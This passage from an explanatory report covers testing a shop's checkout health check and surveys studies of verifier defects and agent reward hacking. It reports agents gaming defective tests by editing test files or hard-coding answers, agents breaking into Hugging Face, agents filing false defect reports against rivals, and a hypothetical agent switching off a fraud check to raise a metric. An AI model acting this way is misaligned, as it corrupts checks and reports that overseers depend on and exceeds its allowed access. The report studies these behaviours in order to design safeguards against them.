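Before relying on `checkout_health`, the shop should run it on cases whose correct verdict it already knows. At a minimum, these should include a scripted repair and an idle run, as in Incident-Arena. The five responses make a better set, and the shop can stage all of them in a test environment. If the definition includes a model judge, the same cases can help calibrate the judge.

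A mistake Chen found in his own measurements shows why the do-nothing case matters. He was using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program grades the final state of a database. To work out the correct final state, the program resets the database, carries out a reference solution in it, and never restores the agent's version. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't read the database again. Chen's software did read it again, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work, and an agent that only said goodbye would have passed the database check.

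Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded actions of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, and the one with the highest original score dropped to third place. A fault like this could lead a team to choose the wrong operations agent.

Chen then measured how well eight checks find faults in a verifier. Five test whether the verifier leaves the system unchanged and gives consistent answers, for example when it grades runs in a different order. The other three use known answers: a run that achieves nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an acceptable alternative wording must pass. He deliberately broke verifiers in 21 ways, grouped into seven classes of defect, and tried each in two parts of τ-bench and in a small artificial setting. In 57 of the 63 combinations,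 the broken verifier behaved measurably differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of those 57.

The do-nothing check was the most valuable, because without it defects from three of the seven classes would have gone unnoticed. The reference solution exposed nothing that the other checks missed, but the seven classes did not include a verifier that rejects all correct work. The result of 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown faults, because Chen constructed the defects himself, two of his three settings share the same scoring code, and he could not apply the method to a second benchmark.

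The shop can test its own definition in this way:

| Deliberately broken version of `checkout_health` | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|
| It always returns HEALTHY | Do nothing |
| It counts orders marked as paid instead of real charges | Use the test payment system |
| It reuses data from the previous incident | Judge two incidents in both orders |
| It leaves its hidden purchases in the stock records | Compare the records before and after a check |
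| It treats a failed query as a pass | Cut off one data source |

The last row resembles the defect that Chen's checks missed in all three settings. The broken verifier hid an internal error, so the check on error handling found nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable". The shop should treat such a result as "unknown", not as a pass.

### A channel for reporting a broken check

Even a tested definition will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the agent correctly rolls back the release on a public holiday, when purchases are 30% lower than a week earlier. `checkout_health` returns UNHEALTHY, and the agent has no legitimate way to change the result. It could keep altering a working checkout or look for a way to raise the purchase count.

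Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents game a defective check less if they can report it. The August 2026 study used nine programming problems whose checks reject valid solutions or contain wrong data. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, which gives 360 runs per condition. Some runs had a reporting tool, some had a written policy against changing tests or hard-coding answers, some had both and some had neither. Gomez also tried a single sentence in the prompt:

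| What the agent had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, the odds of gaming fell by a factor of 9.2 (95% interval 5.0 to 16.8), and six of the eight models stopped gaming. The other two, both Gemini models, gamed in 19 of their 90 runs. With only the tool or only the policy, one of these two had gamed more often than with neither.

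The agents don't seem to have used the tool to avoid work. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, though the data can't rule out a loss of about five points. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. Gomez found that automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning and code comments identified the defect in 38.2% of the runs that had the tool, and that adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

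Agents could always have mentioned a defect in their submitted answer. Monitoring found signs of concern in 44.3% of the 1,800 runs, but only 11.8% of submissions mentioned a defect. The tool's effect may come partly from its instructions, which told agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests".

Gomez dropped six models that gamed in fewer than 8% of runs without any remedy, so the 23.6% is not typical of models in general. The figure also includes runs in which the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution, which made up more than a third of the gamed runs in the four main conditions. Nine programming problems are weak evidence about operations, but Matter's results with deployment agents point in the same direction.

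In 15 of the 19 runs that still involved gaming, the agents edited test files. Write protection would have blocked those edits, although the agents might have hard-coded answers instead. The shop should therefore use both measures. A report should go to a person and leave the verdict unchanged; otherwise, the agent could pass by declaring the check broken. Gomez also warns that some competing agents have filed false reports to eliminate rivals.

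### Objections to adding checks

An agent has a harder time finding a fault if it can't see why a check failed, since "unhealthy" could mean that payments fail, a setting is out of range, or a hidden purchase went wrong. Secrecy can also cause other problems. Gomez recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a correct answer they could have submitted, but they continued for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

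The shop can reduce this problem by publishing the requirement and hiding only the test. The agent can be told that every purchase must produce a real charge and that a hidden test purchase failed at the payment step, but not which account placed it. Each result still reveals a little about the test, so the shop should limit how many attempts the agent gets before a person takes over.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good repairs and their errors are independent, five checks together reject 4.9% and twenty reject 18.2%. A false rejection can do more harm than paging someone unnecessarily, because the agent may respond by changing something that works. In Incident-Arena, agents that had made the complete repair passed 69.6% of the time if they changed nothing further and 53.0% if they did, though some of those that continued had good reason to.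 Google recommends a handful of indicators for human teams, because people can't watch many properly. A program can easily evaluate twenty checks, but somebody still has to maintain them and investigate when they disagree.

The most serious objection is that every added check is another proxy. Counting purchases with a real charge comes closer to measuring what the shop wants than counting successful requests, but an agent could raise that count by switching off the fraud check. Most of the extra purchases would be fraudulent, yet the success ratio, the hidden purchases and the three-hour test would not reveal the problem. Only the limits on side effects would block the change, and only if the list of permitted changes did not include switching off the fraud check.

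This objection is weaker when the checks are separate gates than when the shop adds them into one score. An action must pass every gate, so adding one can never let through an action that the others would have stopped. In a weighted sum, extra fraudulent purchases could offset a failure elsewhere. But a new gate can reject a good repair, as happened on the public holiday, so each gate has to catch enough bad repairs to justify the good ones it blocks.
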